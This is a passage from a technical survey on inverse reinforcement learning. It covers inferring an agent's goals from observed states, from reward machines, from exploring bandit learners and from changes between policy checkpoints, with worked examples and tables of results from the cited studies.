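When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device explanation over the agent explanation by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favored the agent explanation by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent explanation, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because reaching the balloon was difficult enough to outweigh the detours. Random moves fit both explanations badly, but the device explanation was more probable,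 with a posterior of 0.92.

The trajectory in which the triangle changed course shows how much the result depends on the candidate explanations. The agent explanation fit much better when the model allowed the goal to change, but under a single fixed goal the same moves looked far more like those of a device. A low score for agency can therefore mean that the observer's candidates don't include the right goal or the right account of how the learner pursues it.

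A longer list of devices creates a different problem. If the observer allows every computable rule and prefers short programs, some of the rules will contain a planner and a goal, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of that planner to the description. This is close to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument about degenerate planners. Orseau and colleagues note that penalizing computing time as well as program length greatly weakens the effect.

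### When the observer arrives late

An observer may also miss the start of an episode and see only its result. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) gives the example of someone who walks into a room and finds an elaborate house of cards. The visitor knows not to knock it down, because nobody would have put that much effort into building it without caring about it.

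The unseen past does not drop out as the unseen future does. If the observer sees a state s*, its probability under a reward R is

P(s* | R) = Σ P(τ | R),

where the sum runs over the trajectories τ that end in s*. Under a reward that makes such trajectories common the total is high, and under others it is low, so the state is itself evidence about R.

Shah and colleagues use the example of a room with a vase in it. Suppose that each time Alice crosses the room, the vase survives with probability 0.98 if she wants it whole, 0.5 if she doesn't care and 0.02 if she wants it broken, and that these three preferences are equally likely beforehand. If the vase is intact after one crossing, the probability that she wants it whole rises to 0.65. If it is still intact after five, the probability is 0.97. If the room also has a carpet that looks the same whether or not she has walked on it, the carpet's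 state gives no evidence about whether she minds walking on it.

Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) finds the feature weights that make the observed state s* most likely. It sums exactly over the possible pasts, one time step at a time, which requires known transition probabilities and an environment small enough to list every state. In tests on small grids, a robot that Alice had sent to a door walked around a vase she had not mentioned. Another robot, given no instructions, saw two apples in a basket and went on to harvest more.

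The method failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When Shah and colleagues replaced her known starting point with a uniform prior over all positions, the robot avoided the vase, because some of the routes she might have taken now went past it.

The observer also has to assume how long Alice has been acting. If the assumed time is too short, her few actions could have served many goals, and the estimate stays vague. If it is too long, the inference about the vase still holds, since the vase would have stayed intact even longer, but the inference about apples gets worse, because someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps cannot have wanted them much.

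Larger environments have too many pasts to add up. Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, sample likely ones instead. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, trains one network to guess the action that led to a given state and another to guess the state before that action. Alternating between them runs the episode backwards. Each update then has three steps:

1. The observer simulates backwards from s* and adds up the features along the way.
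2. From the state where the backward run ends, the observer simulates forwards with the policy that suits the current weights, and adds up those features.
3. The observer moves the weights towards the features of the backward runs and away from those of the forward runs.

If the current weights favour broken vases, the forward runs will break the vase, but the backward runs will not, because they have to end with it intact. The difference between the runs corrects the weights and disappears once the runs agree. The features come from a separate network trained on other data from the environment, because a single state carries too little information to shape them. An observer who tried to learn the features from one state would probably end up with a reward for being in exactly that state.

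Lindner and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics engine. They trained a policy on a known reward and gave the algorithm a few states that policy reached. They then trained a new policy on the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward it earned. They compared the method with a much simpler rule, which rewards the robot for resembling the average of the observed states and ignores how the robot reached them. The table gives average returns over three runs.

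| Task | Policy trained on the true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Averaging, 1 state | Averaging, 10 states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 6 | 3 |
| Cheetah running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,466 | 6,245 |
| Cheetah running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,443 | 12,829 |

The averaging rule did much better than Deep RLSP at running backwards and about as well at running forwards. A state in this simulator includes the speed of every joint, so a single snapshot of a running cheetah nearly defines the task. Simulating the past helped with skills that a snapshot defines less well. From one state of a cheetah balancing on its front leg, Deep RLSP produced a policy that balanced and crept forward, though it sometimes fell over. The averaging rule produced nothing similar. There was no true reward for this skill,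 so Lindner and colleagues judged the results from videos.

They suspect that the falls happen because the simulated past is short, at most ten steps. Longer backward runs accumulate errors, because each guess about an earlier state builds on the last one. The inverse models were also hard to train. The method assumes a single agent, whereas several people would have shaped the state of a real room.

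### Rewards that depend on what came before

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot describe every task. Suppose a robot has to patrol rooms A, B, C and D in order. In any given cell, it should head for B if it last visited A and for C if it last visited B. The robot will seem undecided to an observer who pools its actions in that cell.

A *reward machine* adds the missing memory. It has a finite number of nodes, including a starting node. Each state of the environment has a label, such as "room A". When the learner enters a state, its label and the current node determine the next node and the reward. In the patrol task, the node records which room comes next. The learner knows the current node, but the observer sees only the states and their labels.

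*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) therefore describes behaviour by a *prefix-tree policy*, which gives the learner's action probabilities for each pair of a state and a label sequence that could have led to it. At depth l, the observer knows these probabilities for all sequences of up to l labels. Two reward machines are *policy-equivalent* in an environment if the learner's best policies for them produce the same prefix-tree policy at every depth.

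If the learner acts differently in the same state after two label sequences, the sequences must have led to different nodes of the machine. The observer collects all such pairs and uses a logic solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences in each pair lead to different nodes. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning then supplies the rewards.

Their theorem guarantees that the algorithm returns a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one if it is given a prefix-tree policy of depth |S|u² or more, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of nodes in the true machine. When the true machine and a candidate run side by side, the environment state and the two current nodes can form at most |S|u² combinations, so a longer sequence must repeat one of them. Cutting out the loop between the repeats leaves a shorter sequence that ends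 in the same combination. Any conflict between the candidate and the learner's behaviour must therefore show up within that depth.

For a patrol on a grid of 16 cells with four nodes, the bound is 256 labels. In practice, depth 6 was enough, and the solver found six solutions that differed only in the names of the nodes.

Policy equivalence is weaker than recovering the task. In one example, a robot should stack blocks in configuration a and then b without passing through d. Once it has succeeded or failed, its actions no longer affect its reward, so it acts at random in both cases. An observer therefore cannot tell the success node from the failure node by watching what the robot does next. With up to four nodes, the solver found more than 1,000 consistent machines.

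The theorem also assumes exact action probabilities, known labels and a learner that follows the soft-optimal policy. To estimate the probabilities after every sequence, the observer therefore needs the beginnings of many episodes, whereas the update for the walker could start from the beginning of just one. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) removes the need for labels, and the same depth is still sufficient. The number of histories then becomes the main obstacle. In the patrol task, depth 9 already gave 414 million pairs of histories that had to lead to different nodes, and these took up nearly 25 gigabytes.

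Their remedy is to ask about the histories on which the remaining candidate machines disagree most evenly, so that an answer can eliminate about half of them. At depth 13 this needed only 292,000 pairs, and in the better of two settings it recovered the true machine, up to renaming, in 96.6% of trials. The method requires the observer to find out what the learner would do after a history the observer chooses, which is possible with a saved program but not with a person going about daily life.

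## Inferring utility from the actions of an agent that is still learning

The walker knew the streets, so each of her steps was evidence of where she wanted to go. The film viewer is still finding out what she likes, and the early actions of such an agent reflect exploration and mistaken beliefs as well as preference. Her first four films were comedies, but she may have begun with them because they were at the top of the menu. She may have watched a second because the first was unusually good, and given up when the next three were dull. An observer who treats her like the walker will take the four comedies as a sign that she prefers comedy, even though the record doesn't show which of these causes produced each choice.

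In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) measured how much an observer can be misled by ignoring the fact that an agent is still learning. A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem with a single state, in which each action gives a random reward. Each of the four actions in their bandit gave a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The observer saw five choices and computed a posterior over the four probabilities twice, once with the correct model of how the learner learns and once assuming that the learner already knew the best action and occasionally failed to choose it. The prior was uniform, with a log-density of 0 everywhere. Under the wrong assumption, the posterior log-density of the true probabilities was negative for three of the five kinds of learner, so by this measure the observer would have done better to ignore the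 choices in those cases. With the correct model, it was positive for all five.

More data does not always correct the mistake. Suppose the viewer always picks the genre with the best average so far. The first documentary she tries happens to be bad, so she never watches another. After a year the record contains hundreds of comedies and one documentary, even if she would have enjoyed most documentaries more. In the usual models of noisy choice, errors are independent, but a learner's early bad luck can affect all later choices.

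### Two models of a learner

An observer can recover the reward only if the learner improves in some way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider two versions of this assumption. In both, the learner sees the reward of each action it takes and does all its learning within one undiscounted episode of T steps. The observer sees the states and actions and estimates the reward at every step.

A *no-regret learner* is one whose regret grows more slowly than T. In a problem with a single state, this means that

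max R(a) × T − [R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)] ≤ f(T),

where f(T)/T shrinks to zero. If f(T) = √T, the learner loses at most 10 units of reward over 100 steps and at most 100 over 10,000 steps, so its average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. With several states, the comparison is with the best policy, run from the start of the episode. The assumption limits how much the learner loses but says nothing about how it explores.

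The other model is a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy. At step t it has an estimate R̂ₜ of the reward and chooses each action a with probability proportional to exp(βR̂ₜ(a)). The estimate may start out wrong, but its largest error across actions at each step, summed over T steps, must grow no faster than T^α for some α below 1. With several states, the learner estimates action values instead of rewards, and the condition applies separately to the visits to each state.

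Because β stays fixed, this learner keeps taking worse actions at a steady rate even after it knows every reward. Unless all the actions are equally good, its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so it is not a no-regret learner. The observer can learn from these mistakes, since their frequency shows how much worse each action is.

### Three measures of the observer's error

Abdel Sadek and colleagues score the observer's estimate Rₜ in three ways, and add up the score over all T steps:

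- The *best-response distance* is the true reward of the best action minus the true reward of the action that looks best under Rₜ.
- The *divergence between Boltzmann policies* compares the choice probabilities p implied by Rₜ with the probabilities q implied by the true reward. It is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)).
- The *norm distance* compares the rewards themselves, either by the largest error for any action or by the Euclidean distance between the two lists of rewards.

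Suppose the viewer's true rewards are 1 for a thriller, 0.9 for a drama and 0 for a comedy, and the observer estimates 1, 0 and 0. The best-response distance is 0, because the observer has found her favourite genre. The largest error is 0.9. With β = 2, the estimate implies that she picks a thriller 79% of the time, when the true figure is 51%, and the divergence is 0.24. A service that recommends only one genre could use this estimate, but one that has run out of thrillers could not, because the estimate rates dramas and comedies equally.

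For each measure, the question is whether some observer can keep the total error growing more slowly than T. The answer for each measure is the same whether there is one state or several.

| Learner | Best-response distance | Divergence between Boltzmann policies | Largest error for any action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | Proved possible | Proved impossible | Proved impossible |
| Converging to a Boltzmann policy | Conjectured possible | Conjectured possible | Proved possible |

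A small norm distance already implies a small best-response distance, because if every estimated reward is within e of the truth, the action that looks best can be at most 2e worse than the best one. The conjectured entries are for a specific rate. For a single state with k actions, the conjectured total divergence is of order β√(kT), whereas the proved bound on the norm distance gets worse if the learner takes some action only rarely.

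### What a no-regret learner reveals

The impossibility proof uses a learner that never explores. Suppose there are three genres and the viewer watches a thriller every night. She has no regret if her rewards are (1, 0, 0), with the thriller first, or if they are (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), since every choice is then equally good. Her behaviour fits every reward function under which no genre has a higher reward than thrillers.

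The record is the same in both cases, so the observer's estimate must be the same too. But the two reward functions are √(2/3) ≈ 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so by the triangle inequality any estimate's distances to them add up to at least 0.82. Over T nights, the total errors in the two cases add up to at least 0.82T, so at least one of them is 0.41T or more. Watching for longer therefore does not bring the average error down. The same argument applies to the largest error for any action. It also applies to the divergence, because the two reward functions imply different Boltzmann policies and no estimate can match both.

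The observer can still find the best action by copying the viewer. On each night after the first, the observer assigns a reward of 1 to the genre the viewer chose the night before and 0 to all the others. The best genre under this estimate is the viewer's previous choice, so the observer's loss that night equals the viewer's loss the night before. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the observer loses at most 1 on the first night, when there is nothing to copy. The observer's losses on the remaining nights equal the viewer's losses on her first T − 1 nights, which total at most f(T). The total best-response distance is therefore at most 1 + f(T).

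For environments with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that the observer copy the learner's last action in each state, and they state a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. They say the same proof works, but it seems to need a further condition. The best-response distance comes from running the observer's guesses through the environment, so one wrong guess at the start could lead to a state with no way out. The observer would then keep losing reward for the rest of the episode, even if the learner had never made a mistake.

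### Inverting action frequencies

For a learner that converges to a Boltzmann policy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse an *averaging estimator*. The observer counts how often the learner has taken each action so far and finds the reward function whose Boltzmann policy would match those frequencies exactly. If pₜ(a) is the share of past steps on which the learner took action a, the estimate is

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) [log pₜ(a) − average of log pₜ over all actions] + constant.

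The constant fixes the sum of the rewards, which choices cannot reveal. The difference between two estimated rewards does not depend on it:

Rₜ(a) − Rₜ(b) = (1/β) log(pₜ(a) / pₜ(b)).

This is the Boltzmann rule's relation between log-odds and value, with observed frequencies in place of known probabilities. When there are several states, the observer applies the relation to each state separately and obtains action values, which still combine the reward for an action with the value of its consequences.

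Suppose that β = 2 and the viewer spends the first 30 evenings sampling three genres, ten times each. Over the next 70 evenings she watches 50 thrillers, 15 dramas and 5 comedies.

| Evenings counted | Thrillers | Dramas | Comedies | Thriller minus drama | Thriller minus comedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 25 | 15 | ½ log(60/25) = 0.44 | ½ log(60/15) = 0.69 |
| Last 70 | 50 | 15 | 5 | ½ log(50/15) = 0.60 | ½ log(50/5) = 1.15 |

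The estimator treats her even sampling at the start as indifference, so pooling all the evenings brings the genres' estimated utilities closer together. If the last 70 evenings reflect her settled taste, the pooled estimate understates the gap between thrillers and comedies by 40%. This bias shrinks as the record grows, because the first 30 evenings become a smaller share of it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on how quickly the total error grows.

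Dropping the early evenings removes the bias but leaves fewer observations of the genres she seldom chooses. If she had replaced two of her five later comedies with thrillers, the late estimate of the gap would have risen by nearly 0.3, and the pooled one by only 0.09. A stricter cut-off could leave no observations of a genre. At a rate of one comedy in 14 evenings, the last 20 evenings would contain no comedy about 23% of the time, and the formula would then require taking the logarithm of zero. The record also doesn't show when she stopped sampling. An observer could look for the evening on which her habits changed, but that requires a model of how she explores.

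The logarithm causes another delay, because the observer has no estimate until the learner has tried every action. The guarantee covers only the steps after that. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee may be of little use when there are very many actions, as in a catalogue of thousands of films.

### Exploration as evidence

An observer who knows how the learner explores can use the early actions instead of discarding them. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, call this the *inverse bandit* problem, and note that Russell had already asked in his original paper about inferring rewards "by observation during, rather than after, learning". The observer sees one sequence of a bandit learner's actions, but none of the rewards, and tries to estimate each action's *gap*, which is how far its average reward falls below that of the best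 action.

To infer utility, the observer needs a learner that gives up sooner on worse actions, and a no-regret learner may not do this. Guo and colleagues show this with a learner that picks actions at random for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), then commits to the one with the best average reward. Its regret grows no faster than T^(2/3), but the timing of its choices doesn't depend on the gaps between the actions' average rewards. A viewer who samples every genre ten times regardless of how much she enjoys it would give the observer just as little information.

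*Successive elimination* is a common algorithm with this property. The learner takes each remaining action in turn and records its average reward. After n tries of each, it drops any action whose average is more than 2C below the highest, where

C = √(2 log T / n).

The margin C allows for chance error in the averages and narrows as n grows. The learner drops an action as soon as the difference between the averages exceeds 2C, so the observer estimates the gap as 2C at the learner's last try of that action. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the estimated gap is 0.61 for an action dropped after 200 tries and 0.30 for one dropped after 800.

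A similar method works for *upper-confidence-bound* algorithms, in which the learner always takes the action with the highest sum of average reward and margin. Each action's margin shrinks only when the learner takes that action. The observer looks for the last time the learner tried a worse action before returning to the best one. At that point the two sums must have been nearly equal, so the gap is roughly the worse action's margin minus the best action's margin. The proof is harder than for elimination because the learner may have tried the two actions very different numbers of times by then, and Guo and colleagues have to show that both numbers are large enough for the averages to be reliable.

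Both estimators require the observer to know the algorithm and its settings. If the observer knows the algorithm but not the constant in the margin, the estimates are still correct up to a common scale, so the observer can still tell that comedies trail thrillers by twice as much as dramas do. A formula that uses only the number of tries, with the same constant for every algorithm, does not converge to the true gaps even after unlimited rounds.

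Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on every possible estimator. If the learner is expected to take an action n times, there are problems in which the expected error for that action is at least

(1/16) × min(1/√n, 1).

An observer who saw all the rewards would face a limit of the same form, since averaging n noisy rewards gives an error of order 1/√n. The two estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so an observer who knows the algorithm learns nearly as much from the agent's choices as from the rewards.

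The limit creates a conflict of interest between learner and observer. With two actions, the regret is the gap Δ times the number of times the learner takes the worse one. Replacing n by regret/Δ gives an error of order

√(Δ / regret).

Halving the observer's error requires the learner to lose four times as much reward. A learner that explores as little as possible takes a worse action only about log T times in T rounds, so the observer's error shrinks like 1/√(log T). Extending the record from a thousand rounds to a million doubles log T, which reduces the error by only about 29%. Guo and colleagues therefore also consider learners that explore more because they use wider margins. Their lost reward grows like T^α, and their rewards are easier to infer.

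Their simulations agree with the theory. They ran two-action bandits 100 times with different amounts of exploration, and the squared error depended on the learner's regret in almost the same way at every setting. With four actions, the worst actions were the hardest to estimate, because the learner soon stopped taking them.

Guo and colleagues also tested the method on a search for charging protocols that make batteries last longer. Each action was a protocol, and its reward was the battery's lifetime, drawn from distributions fitted to real experiments and physical simulations. The observer could estimate the lifetimes from the order in which the algorithm tested 20 protocols, and the estimates improved as the record grew. The observer can reasonably claim to know the algorithm here, because engineers choose it from a standard list. Guo and colleagues leave to future work learners that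 randomise, as people often do, and problems with more than one state.

### Recovering what the learner believes

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study randomised learners. Their observer estimates the gaps that the learner currently believes in rather than the true gaps, which may differ. If the viewer's first three comedies happened to be bad, her choices reflect a low opinion of comedy, and an accurate estimate of that opinion would misrepresent her taste. They argue that, without further information, an observer can learn only the learner's beliefs from such a record.

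A standard randomised learner uses *Thompson sampling*. It keeps a probability distribution over the average reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw. There is no simple formula that turns the resulting choice probabilities back into beliefs, so Petriconi and colleagues replace the rule with a close approximation that has one. In *v-LITE sampling*, the learner takes action a with probability

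q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a)).

Here μ(a) is the learner's estimate of the action's average reward and σ(a) is its uncertainty about that estimate. The function v rises smoothly from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and κ is the number that makes the probabilities q(a) add up to one. Applying the inverse of v to both sides and solving for μ(a) gives μ(a) = σ(a)v⁻¹(q(a)) + κ, and κ cancels when the observer subtracts one action's equation from another's.

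The observer can work out σ(a) without seeing any rewards. If the learner starts with independent normal beliefs of variance 1 and the rewards have normal noise of variance 1, then σ(a) = 1/√(1 + n), where n is the number of times it has taken the action. Suppose the viewer has watched eight thrillers and three comedies, and now picks a thriller with probability 0.7 and a comedy with probability 0.3. Her uncertainties are 1/3 and 1/2. With the normal distribution as v, the inverse gives 0.52 and −0.52, so the gap she believes in is

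0.52 × 1/3 + 0.52 × 1/2 ≈ 0.44.

After 35 thrillers and 15 comedies, the same probabilities would imply a gap of only 0.22, because a more certain learner needs a smaller gap to choose as unevenly. With a fixed β, the Boltzmann rule would give the same gap in both cases.

The algorithm, called iLITE, applies this calculation along the whole record:

1. The observer finds the action that the learner took most often and uses it as the reference.
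2. For each round, the observer estimates the probability of the action taken and the probability of the reference action.
3. The observer skips the round if the learner took the reference action, or if either probability is below a threshold.
4. For the remaining rounds, the observer computes the uncertainties from the counts and then the gap.

The threshold is necessary because v⁻¹ becomes very steep near 0 and 1. With the normal distribution, an error of 0.009 in a probability near 0.5 changes the result by about 0.02, but the same error changes it by 0.76 when 0.99 is mistaken for 0.999. Once the learner has nearly settled on one action, very different beliefs produce almost the same behaviour. A high threshold keeps the calculation stable but leaves fewer rounds to use, and usable rounds become rarer as the learner improves.

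If the observer knows every choice probability exactly, the recovered gaps are exact. If each estimated probability is within η of its true value, and η is less than half the threshold, Petriconi and colleagues bound the average error by the product of η, the steepest slope of v⁻¹ that the threshold allows, and a term that shrinks as a no-regret learner settles down. For learners that only resemble v-LITE sampling, η becomes the largest difference between their choice probabilities and those of v-LITE, and the bound gains a term for any difference in beliefs. This term is zero for Thompson sampling if it starts from the same normal beliefs, because it then updates them in the same way.

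The average error in these bounds counts each skipped round as zero, so it can fall just because more rounds are skipped. In the simulations, the error on the remaining rounds levelled off once the learner had nearly settled, while the overall average kept falling.

The main practical difficulty is estimating the probabilities, because the learner may change its policy after every action. One solution is to observe a learner that updates only between batches, so its policy is fixed within each batch and can be estimated from the action frequencies. With four actions and 20,000 rounds, the theory guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimated probability is within 0.094 of the true value for batches of 500, and within 0.043 for batches of 2,000. A film service with twelve evenings of data has far less to work with. Larger batches also slow the learner down. Petriconi and colleagues also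 tried estimating the probabilities from the last 20, 50 or 100 actions of a learner that never stops updating, but without a guarantee of accuracy. These estimates generally improved as the learner settled.

Their experiments used simulated bandits with two to eight actions. In the main comparison, with four actions and 2,000 rounds, the observer knew the exact choice probabilities of Thompson sampling and two other randomised learners. The threshold was 0.4, so a round counted only if the learner was almost equally likely to take either of two actions. They kept only the runs that met their theorem's conditions. The choice probabilities of Thompson sampling stayed fairly close to those of v-LITE sampling, while the other two learners differed more, especially with many actions. Using the wrong function for v produced a limited error. These results support the calculation, but the conditions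 were favourable, and the observer also knew the learner's starting uncertainty and the noise in the rewards.

### When the observer can act

All these observers have to wait for the learner to explore. If the viewer never watches another documentary, none of them can find out whether she would enjoy one. In the *assistive bandit* of Chan and colleagues, the observer can put one on. In each round the learner requests an action, and the observer sees the request but may take a different action. The learner then sees the action taken and its reward, but the observer never sees the reward. The observer tries to get as much reward as possible for the learner, so it does not have to estimate the reward function.

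The observer can correct for a learner who explores too little. Chan and colleagues prove this for any learner who most often requests the action with the highest average reward so far. The observer tries every action repeatedly, at increasing intervals, and otherwise takes the action the learner has requested most often. These trials correct the learner's averages, so her requests shift to the best action and the share of rounds spent on worse actions approaches zero. Without the trials, the observer and a greedy learner could repeat the same wrong action forever.

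A learner who does badly alone can be easier to help than one who does well. Suppose a learner repeats an action after a reward of 1 and switches at random after a reward of 0. Alone, she does badly because she leaves the best action whenever it gives a reward of 0. But the observer can infer exactly what the last reward was from her next request, and so can run the best available bandit algorithm on her behalf. In simulations with four actions and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Across twelve kinds of learner, the amount of information the first five requests carried about the best action had a correlation of −0.82 with regret under assistance.

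The benefit depends on the observer's model of the learner. Chan and colleagues trained one neural network to assist each kind of simulated learner, then paired each network with the other kinds. The table gives the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with no assistance.

| Actual learner | Correct model | Model: best average so far, with 10% random choices | Model: already knows the best action, with 10% random choices |
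|---|---|---|---|
| Best average so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Keeps an action after a success, switches after a failure | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit, a model of human choice | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index, close to optimal | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

When the observer assumed that the learner already knew the best action, its assistance harmed four of the five learners. An imperfect model of learning was often better than none, and one of the models helped every learner that had much room to improve. The small loss for the nearly optimal learner comes from imperfect training, since the observer could have avoided it by granting every request.

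When Chan and colleagues made the observer choose between acting and watching, the trained observer went through three phases. It first spread its choices evenly across the actions, so that the learner could find out what they were worth. It then let the learner choose for a while, and finally took the action she seemed to prefer. An observer trained to help someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first phase. Chan and colleagues used only simulated learners and single-state problems, and they call for research into how people learn, because the observer's model of the learner affected the results so much.

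## Inferring utility from the change between policy checkpoints

When the learner is a program, the observer may be able to get the action probabilities that Petriconi and colleagues had to estimate directly from its checkpoints. Two checkpoints also show how the learner changed its policy, which can be informative even when both policies are bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) gives the example of a driver practising on a new circuit, who gets into dangerous situations that an expert would avoid. Suppose that she brakes too late for one bend and leaves the track on nine laps out of ten in her first week, and on seven out of ten in her second. The change suggests that she is trying to stay on the track, whereas an observer who took either week for expert driving would conclude that she prefers to leave it.

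To quantify that preference, the observer needs to know how the learner updates its policy from experience. Researchers have worked out how to invert two such update rules.

### Inverting a soft improvement

*Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) describes two friends, Alice and Bob. Alice learns a board game by playing against her grandfather until she can beat him. He is no expert, so she stops improving early. Bob watches but does not share a language with either of them. He wants to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play changed, and then to play better than both of them.

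Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner makes *soft policy improvements*. The learner works out the action values of its present policy, including a bonus for keeping its choices varied, and then adopts the Boltzmann policy for those values. If π₁ is the first checkpoint and π₂ the second,

π₂(a|s) = exp(βQ₁(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ₁(s, b)).

Here Q₁(s, a) is the soft value of taking action a and then carrying on with the old policy π₁. The probabilities in the second checkpoint therefore reveal the action values of the first. Taking logarithms gives

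(1/β) log π₂(a|s) = Q₁(s, a) − c(s),

where c(s) is the same for every action in the state. Potential shaping also changes all the action values in a state by the same amount. The left-hand side is therefore the soft action value of π₁ under a shaped version of the true reward, which we can call R̄. Like any soft action value, it must satisfy the soft Bellman equation for π₁:

(1/β) log π₂(a|s) = R̄(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) Σ π₁(a′|s′) × (1/β) [log π₂(a′|s′) − log π₁(a′|s′)].

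The inner sum over a′ is −1/β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π₁ to π₂ in state s′. Moving it to the other side gives the reward:

R̄(s, a) = (1/β) [log π₂(a|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) KL(π₁(·|s′) ‖ π₂(·|s′))].

In a problem with a single state, every action leads back to that state, so the divergence term is the same for all actions and cancels. If the probabilities of two actions move from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.731 and 0.269 with β = 1 (a temperature of 1), the difference in reward is log 0.731 − log 0.269 = 1. This is correct because a Boltzmann policy with a reward gap of 1 chooses the better action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 0.731.

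With several states, the divergence term can reverse the conclusion. For example, suppose a program faces the choices of the two-part film, with γ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, and begins by choosing at random on both nights. The table shows its first two checkpoints and the rewards the formula recovers from them.

| Choice | True reward | Probability, checkpoint 1 | Probability, checkpoint 2 | Recovered reward |
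|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow first half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 1.16 |
| Comedy | 8 | 0.50 | 0.65 | −0.86 |
| Second half | 10 | 0.50 | 0.993 | −0.01 |
| Switching off on the second night | 0 | 0.50 | 0.007 | −10.01 |

The program now picks the slow film less often, although the slow film is the better choice. It calculated the slow film's value as if it would keep choosing at random and so miss the ending half the time, which gave 6.7, against 8 for the comedy. An observer who looked only at the log-probabilities would conclude that the comedy is better.

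The divergence term corrects this. The divergence in a state, divided by β, is how much value the state gains when the learner makes its next choice there with the new policy instead of the old one. The program's behaviour on the second night changed a lot, with a divergence of 1.81, so the formula adds 2 × 0.9 × 1.81 = 3.26 to the reward for the slow first half. Under the recovered rewards, the slow film and its ending are together worth 1.14 and the comedy is worth −0.86. The difference is 2, the same as under the true rewards. Although neither checkpoint favours the slow film, a new policy trained on the recovered rewards will choose it.

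The recovered rewards look nothing like the true ones because they still contain an unknown potential. One exact improvement therefore gives the observer the same amount of information as complete knowledge of a fixed Boltzmann policy. If the two checkpoints are identical, the divergence is zero and the formula reduces to the log-policy reward that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch discuss. The advantage of watching a learner is that the observer doesn't have to wait for it to finish learning.

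### Combining several improvements

Each pair of consecutive checkpoints has its own potential, so the observer can't simply average the rewards recovered from different pairs. Jacq and colleagues instead fit one reward function to all the pairs, allowing each pair its own potential. If the observer also knows that the true reward depends only on the state, a similar fit can recover it up to a constant in a deterministic environment.

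An observer who sees only trajectories has to estimate the policies as well. Jacq and colleagues assume that the observer has a separate batch of trajectories from each policy, and proceed in four steps:

1. The observer fits a policy to each batch by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that keeps the policy from becoming too certain.
2. The observer trains a second function to estimate the divergence between consecutive policies in each state.
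3. The observer sets the initial reward to the log-probability of each action under a policy that imitates the last batch.
4. The observer adjusts the reward and all the potentials together until they agree as closely as possible with the formula.

Jacq and colleagues added the third step because, without it, the rewards fitted in larger environments did not generalise to unfamiliar states. The result therefore depends partly on imitating the learner's last policy.

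The first test of the formula used a small grid world with known policies. The learner began with random moves, which scored −19.7, and one soft improvement raised its score to 0.72. From these two checkpoints, the observer recovered a reward whose best policy scored 5.68, the maximum. The result confirms the algebra, since the calculation used exact probabilities and the learner followed the assumed rule.

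In a harder test, the observer had 1,000 state–action pairs from each policy instead of the policy itself. Only one of the four learners used soft policy improvement. Of the others, soft value iteration and Q-learning update value estimates rather than evaluating a whole policy, and the third learner's "random improvements" were mixtures of the random and the optimal policy. The table gives averages over ten runs.

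| Learner's algorithm | Improvements observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random improvements | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

The observer did better than the learner in three cases and slightly worse with Q-learning, where the difference was well within the spread between runs. The number of improvements varied with the algorithm, so the table doesn't show how much each additional checkpoint helped.

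The observer also assumed a temperature of 0.7 when the true one was 0.3. Because 1/β multiplies the whole formula, this error scales every reward by the same factor and doesn't change their order.

Jacq and colleagues then moved to four simulated robots in MuJoCo. The learners used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy. The observer saw 2,048 state–action pairs from each selected update, recovered a reward, and trained on it for two million steps, starting from an imitation of the last policy it had seen. On a scale where 0 is the score of the first observed policy and 1 that of the last, the observer reached these scores:

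| Robot | Learner's updates observed | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, an arm that reaches for a target | 10 to 20 | 1.54 ± 0.11 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 30 to 40 | 1.40 ± 0.25 |
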